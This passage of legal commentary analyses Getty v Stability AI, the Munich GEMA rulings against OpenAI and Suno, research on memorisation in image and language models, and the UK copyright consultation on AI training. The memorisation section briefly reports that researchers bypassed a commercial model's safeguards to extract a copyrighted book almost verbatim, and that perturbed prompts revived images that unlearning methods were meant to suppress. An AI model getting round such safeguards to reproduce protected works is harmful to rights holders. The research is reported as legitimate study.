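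Getty's interpretation would also reach far beyond AI. Taylor Wessing described it as a "but for" argument, in which the weights count as a copy because they would not exist without the copies. The firm warned that the same reasoning would apply to any article produced with the benefit of an infringing work at any stage. Suppose a factory abroad makes chairs with a cutting machine running pirated software. The machine copies the program into its memory whenever it runs, so copying takes place as each chair is made, and under *Sony v Ball* even a momentary copy counts. On a literal reading, every chair imported into the UK would be an infringing copy of the software.

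Getty could reply, correctly, that the weights depend on the content of its photographs in a way that a chair does not depend on the code of a cutting program. But section 27(3) contains no such test. A court that accepted Getty's literal reading would have to add some limit of its own, just as the judge did when she required the article to be or contain a copy. Her limit at least comes from the word "copy" in "infringing copy", the phrase Parliament was defining.

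For these reasons, her interpretation seems the better one, although the question is not easy. Ives and colleagues thought an obvious ground of appeal was whether she had given enough weight to the explicit wording of section 27(3). IPKat reported that she said "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" when she gave permission to appeal. Sookman (2025) agreed with her in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, noting that secondary infringement in Commonwealth countries generally concerns dealings in copies, not the process behind them. He called the ruling the first of its kind in the Commonwealth and expected it to influence other Commonwealth courts, though it does not bind them.

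The law firm CMS supported the result but questioned the statement that the weights had never contained a copy. It gave the example of a model trained on a single work, whose weights would inevitably contain that work. The firm suggested that it might be more accurate to say that Stable Diffusion no longer contained copies. The judge would then have had to explain when an article stops being an infringing copy, a difficulty that did not arise given her factual finding.

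There was no evidence that the weights had ever held one of Getty's pictures and then lost it, and each training step combined the effects of thousands of pictures. The example still shows that a model's training data and training method determine whether its weights contain a copy. The judge's conclusion is consistent with this, because she ruled on a model "such as Stable Diffusion" that does not store or reproduce the works in question. A claimant who proved memorisation of a particular work could therefore still succeed under her test.

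JWS contrasted the copyright ruling with the trade mark ruling, in which the judge held Stability responsible for watermarks because the training data shapes the weights, which control what the model produces. In the copyright claim, she treated the copying of that data as irrelevant.

The two positions are compatible because the trade mark issue was who was responsible for a sign that appeared in a picture, while the issue under section 27 was whether the weights were a copy of a photograph. The watermarks show that the weights can retain a pattern well enough to reproduce the name iStock accurately. But that name appeared on a great many training pictures, and Getty's copyright claim concerned the photographs beneath it.

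### Training abroad and importing the result

Getty's barrister warned that a narrow interpretation of "infringing copy" would let developers evade copyright by training models abroad and then importing them. The judge answered that the Act protects owners against copying. If a model is not an infringing copy, she said, Parliament cannot have intended section 27 to cover it. This answer is partly circular, because the parties disagreed about what Parliament had meant by an infringing copy. It makes more sense together with her view that section 27 is about copies, since a court cannot extend the Act to other products merely to close a gap.

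Laddie had faced a similar problem in *Sony v Ball*. Ball said that he exported about 90 per cent of his chips, and the consoles that used them would copy games abroad, where UK copyright does not apply. Sony's barrister argued that a trader could escape the law by selling only for export, and proposed an interpretation that he admitted would stretch the wording. Laddie rejected it, and said that later amendments to the Act had largely filled the gap, if there was one.

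Several lawyers thought the ruling left a serious gap. Penningtons wrote in *Copyright and AI* that, apart from the point about articles, "a gaping hole in copyright law remains". Ives and colleagues said rights holders may see the decision as allowing developers to train models in countries with favourable laws and then bring them into the UK without risking secondary infringement. TechnoLlama described as ironic the fact that the UK's narrow exceptions encourage developers to train elsewhere, where British copyright owners cannot sue them under UK law.

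CMS defended the outcome by arguing that copyright is territorial, and that treating the weights as an infringing copy would get around that principle and exceed what Parliament intended. This is less convincing than the argument about the word "copy". Section 27(3) exists to apply British standards to things made abroad, and Getty was complaining about importation and distribution in the UK. If the weights had contained Getty's photographs, training the model in America would not have protected Stability from this claim.

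In Australia, according to JWS, importing an article from another country that belongs to the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, generally does not infringe copyright if the article was made lawfully in that country. An Australian claim over a model trained in the United States would therefore often depend on American law. Under section 27(3) of the British Act, by contrast, the law of the place of manufacture is irrelevant. If Getty's interpretation were correct, a model could be an infringing copy in the UK even if an American court had held that training it was lawful.

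## What the judge found in case the copyright ruling is reversed

The copyright claim failed because Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that the model's weights had never contained Getty's pictures. She still wrote about 150 paragraphs on the questions that would matter if a higher court disagreed. Trial judges often do this when an appeal is likely, because they have heard the witnesses and an appeal court normally works from the facts they found. The Court of Appeal could then apply its own interpretation of "infringing copy" to those facts without ordering a second trial. When she gave Getty permission to appeal, she described the issue as "a pure question of law". Her extra findings could therefore decide much of the case between Getty and Stability, although they do not bind judges in other cases.

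### Importing a model by downloading it

Stability had put the weights of v2.x and of three SD XL versions (0.9, Base 1.0 and Turbo) on Hugging Face. The High Court found that downloading them onto a computer in the UK amounted to importing them. Stephan Auerhahn, a former Stability engineer, agreed in cross-examination that there had been many such downloads. The judge thought the number might be in the millions, and Stability did not dispute this in closing.

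Section 27(3) of the CDPA requires only that somebody has imported the article, so it did not matter whether the importer was Stability or the user. Section 23 makes it a separate infringement to distribute an infringing copy in the course of business, and the judge held that Stability had distributed the weights in this way. She reached the same conclusion about downloads under a licensing programme through which Stability had offered SD XL Turbo since December 2023.

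Getty's interpretation could also affect British businesses that use the model. Section 23 covers possession in the course of business, so a design studio in Leeds that downloaded SD XL for client work would possess an infringing copy. It would be liable if it had reason to believe the copy was infringing.

### Models that stay in the cloud

Users of DreamStudio, which ran abroad, never received a copy of the model, and Getty accepted that using the service did not involve importation. The judge concluded that "the provision of remote software services" could not be secondary infringement, whichever way the Court of Appeal interpreted the Act. She reached the same conclusion about Stability's Developer Platform.

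The effect of a Getty victory would be greatly limited because it would not cover models whose weights stay on foreign servers. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI* points out that developers build most generative models abroad and offer them in the UK only once they are ready. Developers that release their weights for download would face claims from copyright owners, but a competitor that trained on the same pictures and kept its weights abroad would not, even if it had far more British customers.

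A Getty victory would give cloud companies a reason to keep their servers abroad. A company that copied its weights to a British data centre, perhaps to give customers a faster service, would bring them into the country and possess them there for business. Keeping the servers abroad would protect a company only against claims about importing or possessing the weights. Stability infringed Getty's trade marks through its hosted services, and the court never decided whether generated pictures can infringe copyright.

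Getty conceded the point about DreamStudio, so the judge heard no argument against it. Another copyright owner could contest it, but would have to explain how a model enters the UK when its weights stay abroad.

### What Stability knew

Getty also had to prove that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that the model was an infringing copy. Stability argued that it did not believe the model reproduced anything from the training data. This would have been a good defence if Getty had claimed that the weights contained copies, but Getty claimed that training on unlicensed copies was enough to make the model an infringing copy. The judge therefore considered what Stability knew about the training.

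The judge found that Stability knew, or had reason to believe, that copyright protects pictures like Getty's, that LAION had compiled its datasets from a public archive of the web, and that the copyright owners had not consented. Stability also had reason to believe that the training data included pictures with Getty's watermark, because the model could not otherwise have generated it. Cedric Wagrez, Stability's head of data strategy, said he understood that it was "problematic having Getty Images in the dataset".

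Stability called no witness specifically to deal with its knowledge. The judge relied largely on documents, including these:

| Date | Document |
|---|---|
| 7 June 2022 | In an internal chat that included Mostaque, participants discuss removing watermarks from the data and perhaps using only public domain material. They expect complaints from copyright owners who have received no payment, and "a ton of noise" even if the training proves lawful. |
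| 16 January 2023 | Getty's letter of claim accuses Stability of scraping its content and using it to train models without consent. |
| 4 February 2023 | Rombach and others discuss ways to remove watermarks from the training data. |
| 8 February 2023 | Joe Penna of Stability writes in an email that every model in development, including SD XL, is "not releasable", and lists copyright as an issue. |
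| 10 March 2023 | Conner Ruhl of Stability reports "watermarks and furniture" 20 per cent of the time. |
| 6 April 2024 | Richard Vencu writes that addresses with "getty" in their domain clearly come from a Getty website. |

The June 2022 chat is the most important of these because it took place before Stability released any version. Stability received the letter of claim after it had released v2.0 and v2.1, so the letter cannot show what Stability knew when it released them. Penna's email mentions logos and artworks that the models might replicate, which concerns the output more than the training. Vencu's message came after the release of every version in the case.

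On the judge's approach, Stability needed only to know the relevant facts, not to predict how a court would interpret section 27. This matters because the law was unsettled and the judge agreed with Stability's interpretation.

Stability's knowledge may no longer be in dispute. After the trial, the parties gave the judge an agreed chart of the questions she had to decide, which recorded that Stability admitted knowledge if Getty's interpretation was correct. She had not understood this to be Stability's position at trial, so she made her own findings.

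### Who owned the photographs

Even if the model was an infringing copy, Getty could sue only over pictures it held the necessary rights to. Of the thirteen sample works still in the case, Stability accepted Getty's ownership of five and disputed it for another five. The remaining three belonged to outside contributors, so Getty's right to sue over them depended on its licences.

Getty needed only one undisputed work to bring the claim, but it asked the judge to decide the five disputed ones to help it argue later about remedies. All five decisions depended on the photographers' employment, because under section 11 of the CDPA an employer normally owns the copyright in work that an employee makes in the course of the job.

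Getty lost on two pictures of storm clouds over the Gabba that Mark Kolbe took in November 2015. Getty said that his employer was Getty Images Sales Australia, and its personnel records listed him as working for that company since 1998. But the company did not exist until 2006, and his only contract was with a different Getty company. The judge could not conclude that Getty Images Sales Australia employed him when he took the pictures.

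The documents about Rick Diamond, who photographed an interview with the singer Glen Campbell in 2011, were also puzzling, but the judge accepted a long-serving Getty manager's evidence about which company paid the photographers in his office. Getty also established that it owned Andreas Rentz's portraits of Eric Dane and Christopher Nolan. Rentz's German contract gave his employer "the sole right to exploit" his pictures, and Stability argued that this was only a licence. The judge said the employer already owned the pictures, so Rentz did not need to transfer anything. She presumed that German law was the same as English law because neither side had presented evidence of it.

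Getty therefore owned eight of the thirteen remaining works. The problem with the Gabba pictures shows how hard it would be for Getty to prove that it owns millions of photographs, even those taken by its own staff.

### When a licence is exclusive

Getty could sue alongside its contributors only if their licences were exclusive, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Exclusive licences* explains. Section 92 of the CDPA requires a written licence, signed by or for the owner, that excludes everyone else, including the owner, from exercising the right it covers. An owner can divide the rights between licensees by territory or type of use, but cannot give the same exclusive right to several companies, even if they belong to one group.

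That last rule defeated many of Getty's older agreements. They were governed by New York law, which allows several companies to share an exclusive licence. The results for the agreements in dispute were:

| Agreements | Exclusive under section 92? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Getty contributor agreement #2, February 2007 | No | It defined "Getty Images" as the whole group |
| Getty contributor agreements #3, #8, #10, #11, #13, #30 and #32, July 2007 to October 2011 | No | "Getty Images" included the group "where the context implies" or "infers", and the judge read the licence clause that way |
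| Getty contributor agreements #17 and #19, June 2014 to December 2018 | Yes | The main company could sublicense its rights to the others, which would be pointless if they already had them |
| iStock agreements #34 to #38 | Yes | A vague clause about contributors licensing their own work "occasionally" did not undermine the exclusive grant |

The judge's final list of failed agreements omits #8. This is probably an oversight, because she used #8 as her main example when explaining why that group failed.

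The effect may be smaller than it appears from the table, because a new contributor agreement replaces the old one and covers everything the photographer has already submitted. A photographer who joined in 2008 and signed the 2014 version could therefore have given Getty an exclusive licence for the older pictures too. Getty would have difficulty with contributors who never signed a later version.

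Signatures caused another problem. Both sides accepted that typing "I agree" or clicking "I Accept" on a website counts as signing. But when iStock moved its contributors to new terms in 2017, it let them put off replying, and after a certain date treated them as having accepted. Getty conceded that contributors who had not replied had not signed.

Two of the sample pictures came from iStock contributors, Devon Stephens and Nikolay Pandev. Both had written letters recalling that they joined online, so the judge found that they had signed earlier agreements, but she did not have enough evidence that either had signed the 2017 version. She refused to assume that other contributors had signed just because these two had. Her interpretation of a sample agreement applies to the other agreements in its group, but Getty would still have to prove each contributor's signature if Stability challenged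 it.

Even if a licence fails, the photographer still owns the copyright and can sue. Getty's agreements also let it control claims, which the judge said included bringing them in the contributor's name. Suing this way is practical for a few valuable photographs, but much less so for the work of more than 50,000 contributors.

### The 12 million pictures

Getty's letter of claim alleged that Stability had scraped 12 million links to Getty's content. According to CMS, Getty claimed in the lawsuit that the first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on 12 million of its photographs, videos and illustrations, including 7.3 million copyright works. For the second version, the figures were 7.5 million items, including 4.4 million copyright works. Squire Patton Boggs' *Getty Images (US) Inc and Others v Stability AI Limited* gives only the figures for copyright works.

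Stability admitted that LAION-2B-en, one of the training datasets, listed about 12.3 million Getty items. The first stage of training for v1.x processed only about a fifth of that dataset. If it drew evenly from the dataset, it would have used roughly 2.5 million Getty items.

Managing IP's *Getty targets AI image generator in landmark copyright suit* mentions an unrelated figure of 12 million, the size of a sample of training images that other people had analysed. Of those images, 15,000 came from Getty.

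The judge declined to find how many Getty pictures had been used. She did not need a number to decide the remaining claims, and counting copyright works would have meant investigating who held the rights in each. Nobody had shown how well the filters worked, and she gave little weight to Getty's own count because the witness who presented it had a limited understanding of how it was produced. By the end, Getty asked only for a finding that the number could not have been substantially below "millions", which the judge called vague and irrelevant.

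### Additional damages

Section 97(2) of the CDPA lets a court award additional damages for copyright infringement, particularly where it was flagrant. Getty said that Stability knew the model was an infringing copy, had built its business on infringement and had shown a "cavalier attitude" to other people's rights. Getty also relied on 2006 regulations that cover intellectual property more generally.

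The judge refused because Getty had lost or abandoned its copyright claims, and she could not tell whether the trade mark infringements were widespread. She added that Getty might be able to make such a case in the country where the model was trained.

Most of this reasoning, unlike the judge's findings on importation and knowledge, would not survive a successful appeal, because it assumes that Stability did not infringe copyright. Getty could then ask for additional damages again and cite the chat of June 2022. The court would also have to assess ordinary damages, since the 2025 trial dealt only with liability.

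### Which versions would make Stability liable

Suppose that the Court of Appeal accepts Getty's interpretation of section 27(3) and agrees that an article can be intangible. One of the sample works is a photograph by Gregory Shamus, a Getty employee. Stability accepts that Getty owns the copyright, and has agreed not to contest that the picture was used to train v1.4, v2.x and SD XL. Its liability for that photograph would depend on how people in the UK used the model:

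| Version | Weights downloaded in the UK | Hosted access from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| v1.4 | Not liable, because CompVis published the files | Not liable |
| v2.0 and v2.1 | Liable | Not liable |
| SD XL Beta | Not available to download | Not liable |
| SD XL 0.9, Base 1.0 and Turbo | Liable | Not liable |
| v1.6 | Apparently not available to download | Not liable |

The judgment is inconsistent about v1.6. The judge says early on that Stability never published its weights, but later includes v1.6 among the versions distributed through Hugging Face. The earlier statement is more detailed and fits the evidence that people used v1.6 through the Developer Platform. If it is correct, v1.6 was not imported and Stability would not be liable for it.

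## Whether a model can contain copies: later rulings in Europe and research on memorisation

Getty never tried to prove that Stable Diffusion's weights contained its photographs, so the High Court did not have to decide what would count as proof. A court in Munich has since had to decide that question twice, in claims brought by GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers. The developers in both cases denied that their models contained the works, but GEMA largely won.

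### Song lyrics in ChatGPT

The Munich Regional Court I decided *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025, a week after the Getty judgment. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach and "Über den Wolken" by Reinhard Mey. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA alleged that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the language models behind ChatGPT, on these lyrics without a licence, and that the models had memorised them.

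GEMA's evidence came from ChatGPT's answers. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) describes how the chatbot responded to simple queries with large parts of the lyrics verbatim. A request for the lyrics of a named song contains almost none of them, so unless the chatbot looks the song up online, the words must come from the model. According to the court's press release, OpenAI replied that its models store no specific training data and only reflect what they have learnt from the dataset as a whole. It also said that users were responsible for the answers.

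The court compared the answers with the lyrics in the training data. The texts were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence, so it concluded that the lyrics were "reproducibly contained" in the models, in the words of Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

A language model writes by estimating how probable each possible next word, or part of a word, is after the text so far. Nobody can read lyrics directly in the model's weights, but the probabilities can favour the right words so strongly that the model outputs the lyrics. EU law gives copyright owners control over reproduction "by any means and in any form". The court held that this covers lyrics recorded only as probabilities, and that the model's answers were further reproductions.

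OpenAI also relied on Germany's text and data mining exception, which permits copying for computer analysis. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied the exception to the copies made to compile training data, but not to the training itself. In the court's view, a model that memorises a song does more than extract information from it.

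The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. It also upheld GEMA's claims for information and damages, but dismissed a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

### Songs in Suno's music generator

*GEMA v Suno*, decided on 31 July 2026, is closer to Getty's case because Suno, an American company, has a model that generates music rather than text. GEMA sued over six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* reported that nobody disputed that the songs were used in training.

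Suno said that its system neither stored nor reproduced the songs, and that the outputs resulted mainly from GEMA's prompts. But Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the prompts as relatively simple. GEMA argued that the outputs largely matched the songs in melody, harmony and rhythm. The judges made their own musical comparison, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*.

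In the OpenAI case, the court had described the lyrics as taken over "completely". An audio model discards much of the detail in a recording, so an exact copy was unlikely in the Suno case. Conventus Law explains that the court relaxed the requirement of complete copying. Under the relaxed test, a model memorises a work if its weights take over at least part of the content, beyond the patterns and correlations that training normally extracts. The test depends on which part of the work the model has taken over, not how much.

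Suno also argued that its model was too small to hold its training data. Professor Brox had made a similar comparison in the Getty trial. The Munich court answered that GEMA had claimed only that the model stored these six songs, not everything, and that research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the training data. This answer seems right, because comparing sizes proves little about whether the model stored any one work.

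Suno had trained its model in the United States. The Munich court applied US law to that copying and held that fair use did not excuse it. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* (2026) calls this the first European ruling to find German copyright liability for training entirely outside the EU. The court ordered Suno to stop using the six songs for training in the United States, storing them in the model and offering that model in Germany. Suno must also disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, which have yet to be set. JUVE Patent described the judgment as not yet enforceable. Suno, like OpenAI, could appeal.

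Many specialists reject the idea that weights contain works. According to Pinsent Masons, they hold that a model stores information in an atomised form and assembles it only in response to a prompt. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on IPKat about the OpenAI ruling, objects that the court treated the mere possibility of reconstructing a text as a copy. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* distinguishes the ordinary copies made while preparing data from the finished model, which it calls "a huge matrix of weights".

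The form in which a model stores a work is, on its own, a weak objection to the claim that the model contains a copy, because nobody can read a song in the bytes of a compressed audio file either. The role of the prompt is a better objection. If a user has to type in half of a lyric to get the rest, it is less clear how much of the text comes from the model, and that has to be measured.

### How researchers measure memorisation

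*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines memorisation for use in legal disputes. A model has memorised a piece of training data if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Extraction means a user deliberately obtains such a copy, while regurgitation means the model generates one whether or not the user wanted it. On this account, the copy is in the weights from training onwards, and an output only reveals it. Successful extraction is therefore good evidence of memorisation, but a failed attempt does not rule it out.

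The best-known test on images used Stable Diffusion v1.4, one of the versions in Getty's case. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini, Hayes and colleagues selected the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the training data and generated 500 images from each picture's caption, 175 million in all. They looked for captions that repeatedly produced almost the same image from different random noise, which suggests memorisation, and compared those images with the originals. To avoid matching pictures that shared only a plain background, they cut the images into tiles and judged each match by its least similar pair of tiles.

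The researchers extracted 94 pictures under their strict numerical threshold and counted 109 after checking by eye, or about one in 3,200 of the pictures they tried. They had chosen the most duplicated pictures, so the rate for ordinary ones is presumably far lower. They also tried the 10,000 most unusual pictures in the dataset and extracted none. They used only the original captions, so another method might have found more.

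Imagen, a larger model that Google had trained on less data, memorised more. The researchers extracted three of 500 unusual pictures, although each appeared only once in the training data. Duplication makes memorisation more likely but is not necessary for it.

Removing duplicates from the training data does not eliminate memorisation either. In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* (2023), Webster extracted pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had tried to remove duplicates. Some were what Webster called "template verbatims", in which most of the picture stays the same but certain parts vary. This can happen with product photographs that share a design, because software that looks for exact duplicates misses them.

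Research on language models shows more clearly how these factors interact. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a training text and checked whether they continued it word for word. Memorisation rose steadily with the number of times a text appeared in the training data. A model ten times larger reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the test passages. Longer prompts also increased memorisation rates. The largest model completed 33 per cent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens (the words and word fragments that such models process) and 65 per cent after one of 450.

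Later researchers calculated probabilities instead of checking a single answer. If p₁ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct first token, p₂ to the correct second token, and so on, then the chance of reproducing a 50-token passage exactly is

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀.

The probability of generating the whole passage falls quickly unless the model gives every token a probability close to 100 per cent. If each token has a probability of 90 per cent, the passage would appear only about once in 200 attempts. For the passage to appear half the time, the average probability per token must be about 98.6 per cent.

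Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied this method in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages more than half the time. The researchers later used the model to generate nearly the whole book from its first few words. Yet even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested.

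In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested commercial services, which have safeguards against such copying. After bypassing the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the same book almost verbatim. They obtained only 4 per cent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. The 4 per cent figure does not show how much of the book is in GPT-4.1's weights, because a model can refuse to output text it has memorised.

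The same problem arises with images. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) examined methods that disable the weights thought to hold a memorised picture. The methods appeared to work, but slightly changing the numerical encoding of the prompt brought the picture back. Stability blocked the prompts in Getty's evidence, a cruder measure that could not have removed anything from the weights.

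*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) also gives evidence for why most pictures are not memorised. The researchers trained diffusion models on datasets of different sizes. The models needed about the same amount of training to produce good images whatever the size of the dataset, but the amount of training before they began to memorise grew in proportion to the number of pictures. A developer with a very large dataset can therefore stop training long before general memorisation begins. The experiments were much smaller than the training of Stable Diffusion, and the researchers did not set out to test pictures that appear hundreds of times in the training data.

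These studies support the Munich court's basic inference, because a long, nearly exact match to a particular song is hard to explain unless the model has retained it. They also make Getty's concession understandable, since a model is unlikely to memorise a news photograph that appears only a few times among hundreds of millions of pictures, though it may memorise a famous one copied across the web.

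### The opinion on Google's Gemini

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on memorisation, and its first generative AI case may not require it to. In that case, *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian publisher complains that the Gemini chatbot reused its news articles. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* of 3 November 2026 advises the court on the case but does not bind the judges, who have yet to decide.

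The opinion is mainly about Gemini's answers. Gemini can fetch articles from the web while preparing an answer, so it can copy an article that its weights have never contained. Like Company also relies on the separate right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications, rather than on copyright in the articles.

Szpunar proposed that an answer can infringe this right, depending on two factors set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). One is whether the chatbot got the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall. Facts remain free to use, but the other factor is whether the answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

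Like Company's own example probably fails this test, according to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026). The example is Gemini's summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Gemini added a pool, with precise dimensions, that the article never mentioned.

Szpunar considered the questions about training hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He discussed them anyway, including the status of "the trained model in itself", but warned that some of his views on such matters were provisional. He thought the text and data mining exception generally permits training. This view is more favourable to developers than the Munich court's approach, although a general permission to train does not necessarily cover a model that retains a whole song.

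Memorisation came up at the hearing in March 2026. Hong, a reporter for Courthouse News, wrote that a judge asked Google's lawyers whether they acknowledged the risk. One of them accepted that statistical systems cannot completely rule it out, but said there was no evidence that the model had reproduced specific articles. The court's eventual ruling will bind courts in the EU. British courts may take it into account but do not have to follow it.

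### How far the English and German courts disagree

| | *Getty v Stability AI* | *GEMA v OpenAI* | *GEMA v Suno* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant's case about the model | Training made it an infringing copy, although it contains no pictures | It contains nine lyrics | It contains six songs |
| Evidence of memorisation | None for Getty's works | Largely verbatim answers to simple queries | Recognisable songs from relatively simple prompts |
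| Legal basis | Secondary infringement | Reproduction right | Reproduction right |
| Ruling on the model | Not an infringing copy | Contains reproductions | Contains reproductions |

The rulings differ mostly because the facts did. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith ruled on a model that "does not store or reproduce" the works in question, while the Munich judges found that OpenAI's and Suno's models did both. Getty's claim about the model could also have failed in Munich on the same concession. GEMA's evidence might have satisfied the English test, which Hogan Lovells summarises as requiring a copy in the ordinary copyright sense.

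Section 17 of the CDPA is also about as broad as the EU wording, and the High Court applied it to cloud storage. It would therefore be odd to exclude a song or picture merely because a file records it as weights. Under English law, copying a substantial part is enough, and courts judge this more by quality than by quantity, much as the Munich court did for Suno.

Lawyers could still disagree over the judge's description of the weights as the product of learnt patterns. A developer could argue that a memorised photograph is only an unusually strong pattern. Under the Munich court's reasoning, however, the model has retained the work once the pattern is specific enough to reproduce what the photographer created. No English court has yet had to choose between these views.

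American courts face the same choice. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) predict that these courts will treat a model as containing a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Both took part in the study of memorised books, and Lemley has represented AI developers in copyright cases. They consider this outcome unsatisfying as policy. It would make the existence of a copy depend on the effort needed to find it, but would also prevent a claimant from winning with one lucky result out of a million attempts.

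The courts treated foreign training differently partly because the claimants framed their cases differently. The Munich court judged Suno's copying in America under American law, whereas Getty asked the High Court to apply only UK law. An English court can sometimes hear a claim under foreign copyright law. In *Lucasfilm v Ainsworth* (2011), the Supreme Court allowed one against a defendant based in England, where Stability is also based. Getty has instead pursued its American claims in the United States.

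### What a future claimant in Britain would have to prove

A claim based on memorisation would not depend on how the Court of Appeal reads section 27(3), because the claimant would be alleging that the weights contain a copy. The claim would have to concern a particular work and a particular version of a model. For example, evidence about v1.4 would prove little about v2.0, because Stability trained v2.0 from scratch.

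The claimant would first need to show that the work was in the training data, or that the match is too close to explain otherwise. To show extraction, the claimant would then need a generated picture that reproduces a substantial part of what the photographer contributed, such as the composition, lighting or angle. A likeness of the same footballer in the same kit would not be enough, because other photographers take similar pictures. A picture generated from the photograph itself, using the image-to-image feature, would not be evidence that the weights contain a copy.

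The method should answer the objections raised to Getty's watermark experiments. A careful claimant would record every prompt, setting and failed attempt, and run the same test on comparable pictures that were not in the training data. The original caption is a reasonable prompt for this test, although the judge disregarded such prompts when considering the watermarks. On that issue Getty had to show what real users had received, whereas a claimant arguing that the model contains copies would only need to show what the weights contain, unless an English court adopts something like Lemley and Cooper's test.

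Location would still matter. Downloading the weights in the UK could support claims for primary and secondary infringement, but if the model stays on a foreign server, only the pictures it sends to the UK could support a claim under UK law.

For secondary infringement, the claimant would also have to prove knowledge. The judge's findings about what Stability knew would be of limited help because they concern unlicensed training. A developer may know about that training without having reason to believe that its weights contain a given photograph. Sending the developer a copy of the photograph extracted from the model would largely solve this problem for later downloads, but not for earlier ones.

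Proof that a model contains a copy of one picture would not show that it contains copies of the rest of a collection. GEMA needed evidence about nine lyrics and six songs, all of them famous. Getty would likewise have to choose particular photographs, starting with those that appear most often on the web. Based on the research so far, it would probably fail to extract most of its archive from the model.

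## The UK debate on AI training and copyright law, 2024 to 2026

While Getty's case was before the High Court, the government was deciding whether to change the copyright law the case depended on. In December 2024 ministers favoured letting AI developers train on copyright works unless the owners objected. By March 2026 they had dropped that preference without choosing another, and had left the law on models trained abroad as the High Court had interpreted it.

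### The law under debate

Downloading a photograph in the UK to train a model infringes copyright unless the owner has agreed or an exception applies. Since 2014, section 29A of the CDPA has allowed people with lawful access to a work to copy it for computer analysis, known as text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. They must also acknowledge the source where practicable.

Section 28A permits temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process and have no independent economic significance. Their only purpose must also be to enable a lawful use of the work or its transmission through a network. Pictures that a developer stores on a server for training would be unlikely to meet these conditions.

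According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), neither section covers ordinary commercial training, and several other countries are more permissive. EU law allows data mining for any purpose unless the copyright owner has opted out. For online works, the opt-out must be a notice that software can read. Singapore gives owners no opt-out. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, a defence that courts assess case by case. Most of the 70 or more American copyright lawsuits over AI reportedly involve it.

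British law is less certain about models trained for research and later sold, and about compressed copies. RELX, which publishes academic journals, wanted official guidance that a developer who trains a model for non-commercial research must obtain licences before selling it. Stable Diffusion was trained on pictures that an autoencoder had compressed into a latent space. The government wrote that a compressed picture is still a copy if it retains the original's creative expression, but that it is "a matter of debate" whether latent versions do. An autoencoder can turn them back into almost the same picture, which suggests that they do. Even if they do not, this would rarely help an unlicensed developer, who has to download a copy of the picture before compressing it.

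### The consultation of December 2024

An attempt to broker a voluntary code of practice on training had already failed, as the Linklaters lawyers Berry and Huang recount. The government then held a public consultation from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. It offered four options:

| Option | Effect on the law | Respondents who preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | 10% |
| 1 | Licences required for AI training in all cases, with disclosure rules | 81% |
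| 2 | A broad exception for data mining, with few or no restrictions | Fewest of the four |
| 3 | An exception for data mining unless the owner opts out, with disclosure rules | 3% |

Ministers preferred option 3 and argued that "the status quo cannot continue", according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026). They presented it as a compromise in which developers could train on material freely available online, while owners who wanted to be paid could opt out and negotiate a licence.

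The consultation drew 11,520 responses, mostly from the creative industries. Many people had copied or adapted template letters, so the 81 per cent reflects how well the opponents had organised and is a poor measure of public opinion. Some AI companies also criticised option 3. Several developers of large models expected so many copyright owners to opt out that the exception would be almost useless. OpenAI was concerned that it would have to check for new opt-outs before every training run.

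Creators, by contrast, feared that few of them would manage to opt out. The Creators' Rights Alliance said that doing so for large numbers of works would be "impossible". Both sides therefore had a reason to reject the plan, but they also disagreed about how an opt-out should work. Copyright owners wanted it to apply to a work wherever a copy appeared, whereas developers wanted a signal on the website from which they took the work.

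### The fight over the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025

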